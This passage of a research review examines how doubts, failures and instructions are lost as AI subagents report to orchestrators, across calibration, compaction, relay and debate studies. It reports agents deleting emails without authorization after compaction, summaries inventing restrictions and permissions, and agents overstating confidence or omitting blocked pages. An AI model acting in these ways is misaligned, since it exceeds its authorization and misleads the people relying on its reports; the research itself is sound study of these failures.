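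The order of the phrases looked more dependable, though much of this came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For 11 of the 13 models, the rank correlation between question sets was at least 0.68, where 1 means the same order every time. When Liu and Cohan removed the no-hedge category, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it barely changed for the small Qwen3-1.7B. An orchestrator can probably treat any hedge as a reason to look again, but it has much less reason to distinguish between hedges.

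They also tried a prompt telling the model that it has good insight into its own uncertainty, which earlier work had found to make hedging more faithful by human standards. With this prompt, the phrases moved closer together in the four models they reported.

The experiment differs from a subagent's situation, mostly in ways that make the results look too favorable. The models gave short answers to single questions, and Liu and Cohan say longer reasoning tasks need separate study. The prompt explicitly invited hedges, which an ordinary brief rarely does. A model that repeats the same mistake every time still counts as confident.

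Models seem to hedge too little unless asked to express uncertainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that models favor decisive, helpful-sounding answers over expressions of uncertainty. In one study it covers, models rated their confidence in their own explanations at 94% on average, regardless of the explanations' quality. In another, models were less likely to explain probabilities in more severe scenarios, where a reader would most want them.

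Subagents also overstate their confidence when a developer asks for a percentage instead. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through their tasks gave an average confidence of 77%, but only 31% of the tasks succeeded. By the end, the average had fallen to 65%, still about twice the success rate. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found the same overconfidence with three ways of asking, and suggests this happens because an agent already committed to an action tends to justify it.

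In the checking example, though, the orchestrator can work without accurate percentages, as long as shaky reports score lower than solid ones and someone sets the cutoff. There is better evidence that confidence can separate reports this way, at least late in a run. In *Last Step Matters*, confidence was a weak predictor of failure early on but a much stronger one toward completion, which is when a subagent writes its report. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident on average as they worked, but several got significantly better at telling their successes from their failures once they had looked back over the submitted answer.

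The results do not all agree. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that agents that judged a task after seeing a proposed solution were worse calibrated than agents that judged it beforehand. This may reflect inflated confidence more than poor ranking, but it is a reason to be careful with a confidence score that a subagent adds to its own finished work.

Training could help. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to match its confidence at each step to the outcome of the run. In three simulated environments, the chance that the model gave a step from a successful run higher confidence than a step from a failed one rose from near 0.5, the level of guessing, to between 0.68 and 0.85. Most of the gain came from recognizing hard tasks, and the model remained worse at telling a good attempt from a bad attempt at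 the same task. An orchestrator might still use the model's confidence to send the hard parts to a stronger model.

### Failures that the agent does not notice

To report a failed step, the subagent has to notice the failure and mention it, but it doesn't have to estimate anything. Whether it notices depends heavily on whether the tool returns an error message.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this by breaking tools on purpose. Six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated services, including travel booking and a trading interface. In most runs, one tool call went wrong at a chosen point. Some of these calls timed out, reported that the tool no longer existed or rejected a parameter, all of which produced explicit errors. Others appeared to succeed but returned altered content, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing. Another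 model, which did not know which runs contained a fault, then read the call, the result and the agent's next remark, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

Agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials and a plausible wrong value as one in 58.8%. The second figure overstates how often they detected the wrong value, because the judge also found them reporting a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked normally. The judge agreed with a human coder on 86% of trials. Asking agents in the prompt to check each result made no difference to how often they noticed a problem.

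The models that reason at length before answering noticed faults 9.3 points less often than their ordinary counterparts, but changed their plan 10.4 points more often. Both groups recovered about equally often. Reasoning models may more often work around a problem without mentioning it, which would leave even less for a report to repeat. But Kraishan measured what agents said during the task, and the experiment had no orchestrator, so the share of noticed faults that would reach a report is unknown.

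Real services can also fail without returning an error. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial people-search service that returned 28,417 records for the seniority level "vp" at companies of a certain size. The same search for "vice_president" returned an empty list and no error, because the service's vocabulary contained only "vp". When the company-size range had a hyphen instead of the expected comma, the service dropped that filter and returned 160,884 records, the same number as a search with no size limit.

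Li and colleagues gave 12 models ordinary tasks using live services of this kind. The models detected the silent failure in 12% of cases and never repaired it. The researchers had chosen parameters with undocumented vocabularies, so this rate applies to situations that are already bad and is weak evidence about tool use in general. Several of the researchers work for Monid, whose platform gave them access to the services. Listing the accepted terms in the tool's machine-readable description cut the failures from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89.

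A subagent in this position would report that companies of that size have no vice presidents. It would have no doubts to mention, and its record would contain no error message for a developer to find later. The ministry page that failed to load is an easier case, because the record contains the error and the subagent only has to pass it on.

### Blocked pages in *Lost in Delegation*

Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) studied that easier case in *Lost in Delegation*. They tested whether a model does better at factual web search when it delegates to subagents, and tracked what happened when pages would not open.

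Each prompt asked for several independent facts, such as the publication years of five books or the economic growth rates of four countries. Others asked for the ages of Nobel laureates or the launch years of consumer products. For each subject, one set of prompts covered facts from before the models' training data ended, and another covered later facts, which the models could not have memorized. The later set was much smaller for books (20 prompts against 120) and for Nobel laureates (12 against 34). The team ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B, all models from 2025, in four set-ups: without tools, with direct access to web search, as an orchestrator that had to delegate every item, and as an orchestrator that could choose between delegating and answering from memory. Orchestrators could not search and saw only the subagents' final answers. Subagents ran on the same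 model as their orchestrator, and their standing instructions did not ask them to list sources or mention failed steps.

Models without tools got 53% of the older facts right and 1% of the recent ones. The other three set-ups compare as follows.

| Set-up | Correct, older facts | Correct, recent facts | Page visits blocked | Correct where a page was blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 77% | 75% | 13% | about 73% |
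| Optional delegation | 74% | 64% | 20% | 52% |
| Forced delegation | 77% | 66% | 17% | 54% |

A blocked visit here is one that returned a 403 error, meaning the site refused access. Another 3% of the single agent's visits, and 5% of visits under each form of delegation, returned a page with no readable content. On those items the single agent was right 60% of the time, forced delegation 50% and optional delegation 45%.

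In one case an orchestrator told a subagent to get a growth rate from the World Bank's website. The site's rules for automated visitors blocked the subagent, which did not report this, so the orchestrator sent more requests that were blocked too. A single agent would have seen the error and could have tried another source. It also had a pool of 3*n* page visits for a prompt with *n* items, while each subagent had only three visits. If the prompt asked about five books, the single agent could spend most of its 15 visits on one difficult book. The orchestrator could start up to 2*n* subagents, enough for twice as many page visits in total, but each new subagent started from scratch and could waste its visits on the same blocked page.

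The gap of about 20 points may partly reflect harder questions rather than error messages lost at the hand-off, because the comparison does not control for difficulty. The items with blocked pages differ between set-ups, and Stojanovska and colleagues do not describe matching them. Hard items probably take more page visits, which gives them more chances to hit a blocked page. Under optional delegation, the orchestrators answered 21% of items from memory, so the items they passed on were probably harder than average.

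Orchestrators also often added their own guesses to the briefs they gave subagents. Asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, GPT-5 sent its subagent to find the release year of the Lord Huron song of that name, and the subagent correctly answered 2015. When GPT-5's briefs specified what kind of work a recent title was, they were right only 4% to 6% of the time. A subagent searching for the wrong thing may return a wrong answer even if it opens more pages and reports its errors well.

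Some evidence suggests that blocked pages do extra damage under delegation. Averaged over older and recent facts, delegation lowered scores by about 5 to 7 points, compared with 19 to 21 points on items with a blocked page. But we would expect the same pattern if the items with blocked pages were just harder, since delegation did worse on recent facts generally. Stojanovska and colleagues say only that lost errors "may contribute". A cleaner test would block the same pages for the same questions in every set-up.

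One experiment tested the reporting itself. On the growth-rate questions about 2025, subagents were told to report the address of any page they could not open. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 43% to 51% with optional delegation and from 35% to 44% with forced delegation, still far below the 89% it reached as a single agent. Accuracy for gpt-oss-120b fell from 70% to 62% with optional delegation and from 73% to 64% with forced delegation. With 30 prompts per condition, three of the four new scores fall inside the 95% confidence interval of the original score, and the fourth falls just outside it. The results are compatible with a small benefit, a small harm or no effect. It is also unclear how much an orchestrator without web access could do after learning that a page was blocked, other than send another subagent.

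An instruction to list blocked pages would also miss cases where the subagent guessed. GPT-5, acting as orchestrator, asked a subagent for the release year of the best-known film called *The Calamity Club*, which is actually a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett. The novel came up three times in the subagent's search results, but the subagent guessed 1913, and GPT-5 gave that as its final answer.

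## What is lost when summaries are made from summaries

A subagent normally writes its report with access to its whole record, but whoever writes the next summary often has only the report. The main cause is context compaction, in which a model summarizes a conversation that is about to outgrow an agent's context, and the software replaces most of the conversation with the summary. According to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI do this by default. An orchestrator on a long task may compact several times, and *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that each later compaction builds on the previous summary. A caveat in a subagent's report may therefore have to survive several rewrites before the orchestrator writes its answer.

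### A chain of eight agents

On real tasks it is hard to measure what summaries lose, because nobody can tell whether the writer of a summary omitted a fact or never knew it. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) avoids this problem by using 56 small text worlds and listing every rule of each. In one world the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps display the settings that the dials need. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials are set correctly and the agent has made one further move first. An agent that takes too long loses. The agent sees lamps change and games end, and has to work out which of its actions were responsible. Each attempt, or "life", scores between 0 and 5 marks.

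The rules of every world fit into 300 characters. All six models in the study scored at least 4.61 when they had a note of that length from the designer, and none scored above 2.21 with no information. All of them could follow the rules once they had them, so a low score means that an agent lacked the rules. Layouts and starting values change from life to life, so a route that worked once is no use to the next player.

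Liu then compared two ways of learning a world. In the memory set-up, one agent plays eight lives in a single conversation and keeps everything it has seen. In the relay set-up, eight agents play one life each, and each leaves the next a note of at most 300 characters, based on its own life and the note it inherited. Agents in both set-ups face the same situations in the same order.

All six models learned less in the relay. Liu reports the loss as a share of what the memory agent learned,

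share lost = (*M* − *R*) / (*M* − *S*)

where *M* and *R* are the average scores under memory and relay over lives five to eight, and *S* is the score of an agent that knows nothing. For OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol this is (4.41 − 3.77) / (4.41 − 1.96), or 26%. The share ranged from 19% for gpt-6-astra to 48% for gpt-5.6-luna. For four of the models, a chain of eight agents ended up about where a single agent stood after four lives, and the other two did worse. In a 2021 experiment that inspired the design, chains of people passing on messages about unfamiliar video games had learned about as fast as individuals, though those players could also pass on routes.

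The loss depended on how hard a world was for the model. On the 13 worlds that gpt-6.1-sol solved within two lives as a memory agent, the relay lowered its score by 0.03 marks. On the 23 that it solved after the fourth life or never, the relay lowered its score by 1.01 marks. When one life is enough to work out a rule, the note only has to contain it.

### Splitting the loss into three parts

The relay changes the agent, cuts the past to 300 characters, and repeats the cut after every life. Liu added two more set-ups to separate these effects. These are the scores of gpt-6.1-sol on the ten worlds where it lost the most.

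| Set-up | What the next player receives | What the writer of the note can read | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay (*R*) | 300-character note | Previous note and own life | 1.65 |
| Compaction relay (*C*) | 300-character note | The same, plus the record of every earlier life | 3.47 |
| Record relay (*F*) | The full record of earlier lives | No note | 4.29 |
| Memory (*M*) | Same agent continues | No note | 4.24 |

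Neighboring rows differ in one respect, so the total loss splits exactly:

*M* − *R* = (*M* − *F*) + (*F* − *C*) + (*C* − *R*)

For gpt-6.1-sol, the total loss of 2.59 marks is the sum of −0.05 from changing the agent, 0.82 from compressing the record once, and 1.82 from compressing it repeatedly. A fresh agent with the full record did as well as the original agent. Repeated compression accounted for 70% of the loss, and letting the writer see the full record recovered that part without lengthening the note.

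The corresponding figure for gpt-6-astra is 82%, but it needs some care because fresh agents with the full record beat astra's memory agent by 0.49 marks. This makes one part of its sum negative, so the other two add up to more than 100%. If we measure the shortfall from the fresh agents' score instead, repeated compression accounts for about 60% of it, compared with 69% for gpt-6.1-sol. The weaker gpt-5.6-terra regained only 40% of its loss, and a single compression lowered its score slightly more than the repetition did.

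Choosing each model's ten worst worlds also tends to select some unlucky chains, which exaggerates the gain. Across all 56 worlds, access to the record raised gpt-6.1-sol's score from 3.77 to 4.16, regaining 0.39 of the 0.64 marks it had lost. That is still most of the loss, but the gain in marks is much smaller than on the ten worst worlds.

An ordinary subagent report resembles the single compression, because the subagent has seen its whole record. The larger loss occurs when an orchestrator compacts a history that already contains a summary, or briefs a new subagent from an old subagent's report. Liu doesn't claim that the loss would be the same size in real work. The test worlds are tiny and synthetic, the code isn't public, and 300 characters is far shorter than a typical report.

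### Why a ledger hardly helped

Liu also tried instructions that asked the writer to record doubt explicitly, but the resulting notes scored lower than ordinary ones in each comparison. One version asked for a ledger of what the agent had confirmed, what it had ruled out and what was still open. On gpt-6.1-sol's ten worst worlds, these notes scored 1.57, compared with 1.65 for ordinary notes. With 600 characters they scored 1.95, compared with 2.48. Another version, with 1,500 characters, asked the writer to mark which rules it had verified and to record what it could not explain. It scored 3.49, compared with 3.83 for the plain request.

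Extra room did help ordinary notes, which rose from 1.65 at 300 characters to 3.83 at 1,500, probably because a longer note can include raw observations as well as conclusions.

According to Liu, some rules take several lives to work out, and until then agents have only scattered observations that none of them can interpret alone. An agent writing a summary doesn't know that these observations matter, so it leaves them out, and the next agent can't compare them with its own. Adding a heading for open questions doesn't help, because the agent can list only questions it has already thought of.

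The contents of the notes mostly fit this account. When a note by gpt-6.1-sol stated a rule correctly, the next note did too in 89% of cases, but when a rule was missing, the next note supplied it in only 14%. On 12 worlds where Liu graded both kinds of note, late relay notes stated 24% of the rules correctly, compared with 47% for notes by writers who had the full record. The notes still contained plenty of observations, and on the worst worlds, 65% of the text in gpt-6.1-sol's late notes recorded events from a single game. Its writers passed on observations without being able to tell which ones would matter.

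Something similar could easily happen with the heat pump figures. Suppose one subagent finds the €9,000 maximum on a ministry page whose address contains the word "archive". Another, looking up window insulation for the same person, reads that the ministry cut several grants in January. Neither detail seems important alone, so neither subagent reports it. Together they would be a good reason to doubt the €9,000. The subagents would probably have left these details out even if the developer had asked them to list their uncertainties.

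Liu's experiment measures lost knowledge of rules, not lost confidence. Nobody asked the agents how sure they were, and the grading covers only whether a note contains a rule, not how certain the wording is. One result hints at what happens to confidence. When a note by gpt-6.1-sol contained a false rule, the next note repeated it 60% of the time and corrected it 16% of the time. But false rules were rare, at about 6% of all the rules that late notes could have stated.

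### What happens to hedges

Sometimes the writer does notice a doubt and states it, but the evidence suggests that many of these statements are lost when the text is summarized.

Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026), in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, used a small model, Qwen2-7B, to summarize the transcripts of 74 long Japanese YouTube videos on medical topics. Sixty-four of the videos contained false or misleading claims. Conversational hedges such as "maybe", "I feel that" and "I wonder" fell from about 46 per 1,000 words in the transcripts to 9 in the summaries. Formal hedges such as "it is considered that" became more common, but not nearly enough to offset the drop.

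Words expressing certainty also became rarer, so the summaries did not simply become more assertive. Part of the drop in softening phrases is probably harmless tidying, because spoken Japanese uses many of them as filler. A subagent's report is written from the start, so it would have fewer of these fillers to lose.

Wake and colleagues also had another model judge whether each video was sound. Given the full transcripts, it passed one of the 64 misleading videos as sound. Given the summaries, it passed 32. Accuracy fell from 90.5% to 54.1%, though calling every video misleading would have scored 86.5%. The study doesn't show that the missing hedges caused the errors, because the summaries also lost emotional and social language and gained technical terms. When the researchers instead extracted medical sentences in their original wording, hedging did not change significantly, and the model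 passed nine misleading videos. But extraction also lost content, missing more than three quarters of the relevant sentences in a sample the researchers checked by hand.

*Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) reports a more controlled test, using 60 claims, each written in two versions with the same doubt attached. One version expressed the doubt as a remark in brackets, like "(unconfirmed)", and the other as a labelled certainty field. A model then compressed each claim, together with several filler notes, into 25 or 12 words. A reader that could see only the result judged whether it presented the claim as fact, as qualified, or not at all.

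With Claude Haiku 4.5, the doubt survived in 14% of cases when it was written as a bracketed remark and 30% when it was written as a field. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it survived in 41% and 56%. Padding the remark with extra words did not help. When the doubt was in brackets and the limit was 25 words, Haiku dropped the claim altogether 52% of the time, kept it with its doubt 21% of the time, and stated it as plain fact 28% of the time, which is the dangerous outcome for an orchestrator.

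These limits are much tighter than those of a real compaction. With more room, the strongest model Kwon tried at first kept the doubt every time in both versions. The field also helped least when a claim's sources disagreed, and made almost no difference in those cases with Sonnet. Only seven of the 60 claims had conflicting sources, so this result is uncertain. But disagreement between sources, such as two pages giving different subsidy figures, is a very common reason for a subagent to have doubts.

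In a pilot on ten notes, Kwon tried restoring the missing doubt before the last compression. A check triggered repairs in eight notes, but the model put the doubt back as bracketed remarks, which the next compression removed. None of the final results changed. Ten notes are too few to establish much, but this is what we would expect if each rewrite tends to drop hedges.

Some products strip hedges in normal use. In Kwon's *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), a person mentions early in a long conversation that a colleague, Alice, has been promoted to administrator. Two memory tools that turn conversations into stored facts, mem0 and LangMem, both kept this as a flat statement in four out of four constructed sessions. By then Alice had lost the role, but this came up in a conversation the tools never saw, and nothing in the stored fact suggested that it might be out of date. When the correction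 appeared in the same conversation, both tools updated the fact.

Lost hedges are also harder to notice than lost facts. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports a test in which Claude compressed 2,000 facts about drugs to about a thirty-seventh of their length and then answered questions on 20 of them. It answered 40% correctly and said the information was gone for the other 60%. A model can notice that a fact is missing, at least when asked for it, but a claim that has lost its hedge still looks complete.

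### Instructions that vanish or appear

Hedges are side remarks, and studies have found that compaction drops other side remarks too. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction, a scripted message asked it to continue but didn't authorize any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction to wait, and 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions were among the 75 whose summaries had lost it.

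The team then added instructions of this kind to histories of about 100,000 tokens and tested a range of compaction methods. On average, only 17% of the instructions survived, but results varied widely. GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% in one setting and under 7% in another. In the setting where the researchers varied the wording, calling an instruction important raised its survival rate, but only to 38% at best. Instructions about how the agent should reach its answer survived least often, and a caveat such as "check this figure before using it" is close to that kind of instruction.

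The remedy that worked was to keep the instructions out of the summary. A small model read each of the user's messages as it arrived and copied any standing instruction to a separate list, which the software attached to the compacted context. More than 90% of the instructions were preserved. A similar list of doubts would take more compute, because the small model had to read only the user's messages, and a research task may have just one. Doubts and failures appear in tool results and the agent's own text, which make up nearly all of the record.

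Summaries can also contain rules that nobody gave. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, checked summaries by two small open models for statements about permissions that contradicted the record. The models invented a restriction in 1.2% and 2.4% of their summaries, respectively, and a permission in 0.1% and 1.3%. These rates are probably underestimates, because the AI readers that confirmed the cases saw only summaries that a simple program had flagged.

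Many of the invented restrictions in the main tests seem to have started as a failed step. In one run, an agent tried to publish to "release notes for version 4.2", and the system rejected the request because no target had that name. In its summary, the agent told its successor to get explicit approval before publishing the release notes. Publishing them under the correct name required no approval, but the successor stopped to ask for it in all four reruns. When Chu corrected the sentence, the successor went ahead every time without asking. Across all such cases, though, replacing the invented restrictions with neutral text had no significant effect in Chu's preplanned test. The effect of invented permissions looks larger. Unauthorized actions fell from 24 in 120 runs to 7 when Chu neutralized the sentences, but Chu did that analysis after seeing the data.

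A summary can pass on a failure and still mislead the next agent if it presents the failure as a settled conclusion. *Belief Memory* (2026) gives the example of an agent with "API X failed" in its memory, which becomes less likely to try the service again and so never finds out that it has recovered. Likewise, an orchestrator that reads "ministry website unavailable" in a summary might settle for the trade magazine's figure, though the site may have been down for only ten minutes. The time of the failure and the number of attempts would let it judge whether to try again, but summaries tend to leave out such details.

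### Keeping the record, and what it costs

Liu recommends storing the raw record outside the agent's context and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. Liu says this uses storage rather than context, which is true for the agent that receives the summary, but the writer still has to read the record. That is easy in Liu's worlds, where eight lives probably come to a few tens of thousands of characters. On real tasks, agents compact because the record no longer fits in context.

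Without the original record, the writer of a later summary can't recover what an earlier one left out. *KVMem* (2026) points out that a detail that seems unimportant during compaction can matter later. A longer summary lowers the risk but takes up space that compaction was supposed to free.

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured the trade-off on programming tasks. They interrupted an agent running on Qwen3.6-27B at 181 points across 75 tasks and had a second agent take over. The second agent received the project's files in their current state, either alone or with the full record of the first agent's work, free-form notes, or notes in fixed fields that included one for remaining uncertainty. Each cell below gives the share of tasks solved and the median total tokens the second agent processed.

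| Second agent | Files only | Full record | Free-form notes | Fixed-field notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4%, 1.63M | 52.5%, 0.81M | 51.4%, 0.60M | 50.8%, 0.66M |
| Gemma | 42.5%, 0.74M | 49.2%, 0.30M | 44.2%, 0.32M | 43.6%, 0.32M |
| Devstral | 34.3%, 3.94M | 49.2%, 1.66M | 43.6%, 2.30M | 44.8%, 2.30M |

The full record gave the highest solved rate with all three models. Its median first prompt for the second agent was 87,000 characters, about nine times as long as with notes, but with Gemma and Devstral it was also the cheapest option over the whole task because the agent had less to rediscover. The record solved only slightly more cases than the notes, and each agent tried each case only once. The fixed fields did no better overall than free-form notes, which agrees with Liu's result for the ledger.

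KC and Budathoki also read some of the runs. Some compact notes kept the general account but dropped an exact test command or a warning that mattered for the next edit. With a full record, a second agent could spend much of its effort separating dead ends from useful evidence. Only the agent with the full record solved one task, and only the agent with fixed-field notes solved another. Those notes identified the bug and recorded the first agent's uncertainty about its partial fix.

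This is a favorable case for passing on everything, because one agent inherits one record. But an orchestrator may have four or more subagents, and it stays in charge for the rest of the task. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, Garg (2026) describes working in Claude Code with four subagents running when the orchestrator suggested checking on them. The tool it used returned the full transcript of one subagent, with tens of thousands of tokens of intermediate reasoning and tool output. A second check did the same.

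The transcripts stayed in the orchestrator's context on every later turn. If a transcript is 40,000 tokens long and the session lasts another 25 turns, the model processes a million extra tokens. Garg is more worried about context rot, which can happen even when the context window isn't full. This evidence comes from one person's session, and Garg had no way to measure whether the checks used more tokens than the duplicated work of four subagents, as the orchestrator estimated. Garg now has a standing rule against fetching a full transcript to answer a simple question.

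Developers therefore have good reason to keep the record but leave it out of the orchestrator's context. The subagent, or the software that runs it, can save the record to a file and return the file's path with the report. The path takes up a few tokens, and the orchestrator can open the relevant part of the file if it needs to, or send another subagent to read it. Garg similarly points each subagent to a file of instructions instead of pasting the text into its brief. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which describes an agent that operates a computer through its screen, applies the idea to compaction. The agent's summaries cite their sources, and the instructions to the summarizer distinguish actions the agent issued, effects it observed and claims of completion that nobody has confirmed. An export command, for example, is weaker evidence than a saved file.

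A path is useful only if something prompts the orchestrator to follow it. In the heat pump case, the orchestrator has no reason to open the fourth subagent's record before the others, and opening all four would bring back the problem that Garg describes. A program could search the saved records for error messages while adding almost nothing to the orchestrator's context. It would find the two failed page loads but miss a search that returned an empty list without an error, or a figure that was out of date.

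## How the receiving agent treats doubt

An orchestrator has reason to look further when a report contains a warning, when two reports disagree, or when it is unsure of a figure it received, and how it responds matters. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) analyzes failures in four kinds of agent system, including research and programming systems, and attributes a substantial majority to the orchestrator and 32.4% to the agents doing the assigned work. But the orchestrator's share covers everything it does, including planning, so it doesn't show how often the problem was a badly handled report.

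### A relay between two agents

*Lost in Communication*, a paper on the website of the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, introduced the term vanishing uncertainty and tested for it in the simplest possible system, where a subagent answers a question and an orchestrator relays the reply. The researchers applied four standard uncertainty measures to both agents, using three open-weight models on tasks that involved recalling facts, estimating magnitudes and using tools.

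Across questions, the orchestrator's uncertainty correlated only weakly with the subagent's, even when the researchers held the relayed content fixed, so changes to the message on the way can't fully explain the weak correlation. The published abstract doesn't include the coefficients, models or measures, so it is evidence for the direction of the effect but not for its size.

The likely cause is that each measure concerns the orchestrator's own words. Suppose a subagent researches the heat pump subsidy ten times and finds €9,000 five times and €6,000 five times. Its semantic entropy is 0.69, a clear warning, but it sends only one report, which gives €9,000. If the orchestrator relays that report ten times, it writes €9,000 every time, so its semantic entropy is 0. Its token probabilities are also high because it is only copying a figure from its context. If a developer asks how sure it is,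 it can give a high percentage and be right, in the sense that it has passed on what the subagent found. All of these scores measure whether the orchestrator will write €9,000, but the person wants to know whether €9,000 is correct.

*PropUQ-MAS* (2026), a paper on estimating uncertainty across groups of agents, also criticizes existing measures for treating each output as an isolated prediction. As a result, a later output can look confident even though its input was wrong. The orchestrator still has to act on these estimates, and *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* points out that a hand-off transfers responsibility for the next step along with the information.

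An orchestrator can also be unsure when the subagent was not. If the subagent correctly reports a recent cut to €6,000, but the orchestrator's model learned the old figure in training, the orchestrator may be unsure which figure is right. This would also weaken the correlation, but through false alarms rather than the missed warnings that copying produces. The abstract doesn't separate the two effects.

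A weak correlation between the subagent's uncertainty and the orchestrator's is a more serious problem than a proportional drop. If the orchestrator's uncertainty were always half the subagent's, a developer could double it to recover the original value. When the correlation is weak, no rescaling can recover which reports the subagent was unsure about.

This affects where developers should measure uncertainty. *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses semantic entropy and a related score to decide when to verify an output, ask an agent again or allow more deliberation. On three sets of questions, it gave more reliable results than coordination without such scores. If such a system scored an answer that the orchestrator had only relayed, the score would rarely trigger a check. Running each subagent several times would avoid that problem but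 multiply the system's largest expense.

The two-agent test also leaves out a useful check that real orchestrators can make, sending two subagents the same question to see whether they agree.

### Doubts that other agents read and ignore

In the relay, the orchestrator may never have seen any sign of doubt. It is more worrying if one agent openly disagrees or says it doesn't know, and the others read this and carry on. This behavior, which MAST labels "ignored other agent's input", was rare in MAST, but *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found similar behavior much more often in 3,211 failed group discussions.

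These were debates among open-weight models, not orchestrators with subagents. All the agents in a group, usually three, five or seven, worked on the same question about medicine, finance, ethics, programming or general knowledge. In the first round, each agent answered alone and gave its confidence from 0 to 100. In later rounds, it saw the others' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and was instructed to consider whether they had stronger evidence. Most debates ended when the agents agreed or after five rounds. If they still disagreed, a moderator chose the final answer.

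Language models, mainly GPT-5.4-nano, then labeled what went wrong, and one debate could have several labels. The labels agreed fairly well with human judgments on a sample of 200 debates (F1 of 0.84 for the detailed labels, where 1 is perfect).

| Label | What happens | Share of failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | Agents settle on an answer without checking it independently | 59.6% |
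| Could not recover after unknown | An agent abstains, and the group never reaches a substantive answer | 23.0% |
| Failed recovery after disagreement | Agents notice that they disagree but don't resolve it correctly | 19.7% |
| Corrective signal ignored | A correction, contradiction or warning appears and nobody uses it | 15.4% |
| Poor information sharing | An agent has relevant information and doesn't pass it on clearly | 0.9% |

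Poor information sharing is rare partly because the protocol shows every agent's answer to the whole group. The agents usually had the information that should have made them reconsider but didn't use it.

It is less clear that these failures caused the wrong answers. Premature consensus appeared in 20% of 500 debates that ended correctly and in 71% of failed debates from the same sets of questions. However, the instructions for the model that labeled the failed debates presupposed failure, while the model that labeled the successful ones wasn't told how they had ended. Pitre and colleagues also had a model label 152 pairs of debates, each with one correct and one incorrect debate on the same question, without telling it which was which. It found premature consensus in 134 of the 304 debates, split almost evenly between correct and incorrect ones. Premature consensus is clearly common, but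 this fairer comparison gives little sign that it is more common in debates that fail.

### More agents, more overruled minorities

Pitre and colleagues compared groups of different sizes on the same questions and found no significant drop in failures between three agents and seven. The larger groups made fewer reasoning errors, but they failed more often after an abstention and overruled correct minorities more often. Results varied between tasks. With assigned roles, accuracy on multi-step questions rose from 39% to 51% as the group grew, while accuracy on ethics questions fell from 71% to 56%. The standard groups of seven included gpt-oss-120b, one of the strongest models in the study, but the smaller standard groups did not.

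The table below shows how often agents that were right in the first round, but in the minority, ended up on the winning or losing side, as a share of all debates.

| Agents | Correct minority prevailed | Correct minority overruled |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.87% | 11.37% |
| 5 | 4.11% | 14.67% |
| 7 | 2.50% | 17.70% |

Larger groups have more opportunities to overrule a correct minority. If each agent independently has a 30% chance of being right, the chance that at least one agent but fewer than half are right is 44% with three agents and 79% with seven. But more opportunities should also have let the minority prevail in more debates, and it prevailed in fewer. Among debates with a correct minority, it prevailed in about 41% of groups of three and 12% of groups of seven.

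These rates may be unreliable. On the medical questions, the first-round majority was wrong in 93% of debates, yet 63% of debates ended correctly, and a correct minority received credit in only 0.4%. These figures are hard to reconcile unless many first-round answers were missing or unreadable and therefore counted as wrong.

Following the majority is also often sensible. When the first-round majority was correct, it kept its answer in about 91% of cases. But a wrong majority also kept its answer in about 66% of cases, and the agents had no good way to tell whether the majority was right.

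Confidence scores didn't help much. In *DebUnc*, Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang suggest that confident wrong answers mislead other agents partly because agents don't consider how confident their peers are. In the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, every agent could see the others' scores, but the scores were a poor guide to who was right. By the last round, average confidence had risen 5.5 points to 93 in correct debates and 10.5 points to 89 in incorrect ones, so the gap must have shrunk from nearly 9 points to about 4. A developer who wants to use subagents' confidence should therefore collect it before they see one another's answers.

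### When an agent says it doesn't know

An abstention is the clearest way for an agent to express doubt, because it can't be mistaken for a confident answer. Of the debates outside programming, 46% included at least one reply of "unknown". Of these replies, 53% gave some reasoning but no answer, and 37% were blank, possibly because of a technical fault. Abstaining sometimes went against the agent's instructions, since one version of the first prompt told agents to choose the best answer even if they were unsure.

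After abstaining, an agent gave a definite answer in the next round about half the time, but on medical questions it abstained again in 89% of cases. The label for groups that never recovered from an abstention applied to 37.3% of failed seven-agent debates and 20.9% of other failed debates. Some of that difference arises because a larger group is more likely to include an agent that abstains.

Pitre and colleagues trained a small statistical model to predict, one round ahead, when a group would fail to recover from an abstention. The model used only the pattern of answers and confidence scores, not the messages themselves. It caught 74% of cases, and 88% of its warnings were right. A rule that gave a warning whenever an agent abstained caught 92% of cases, and 74% of its warnings were right. The rule did about as well overall, as expected, because the failure always begins with an abstention.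 A developer can therefore get most of the benefit from a single line of code that sends any "unknown" back for more work.

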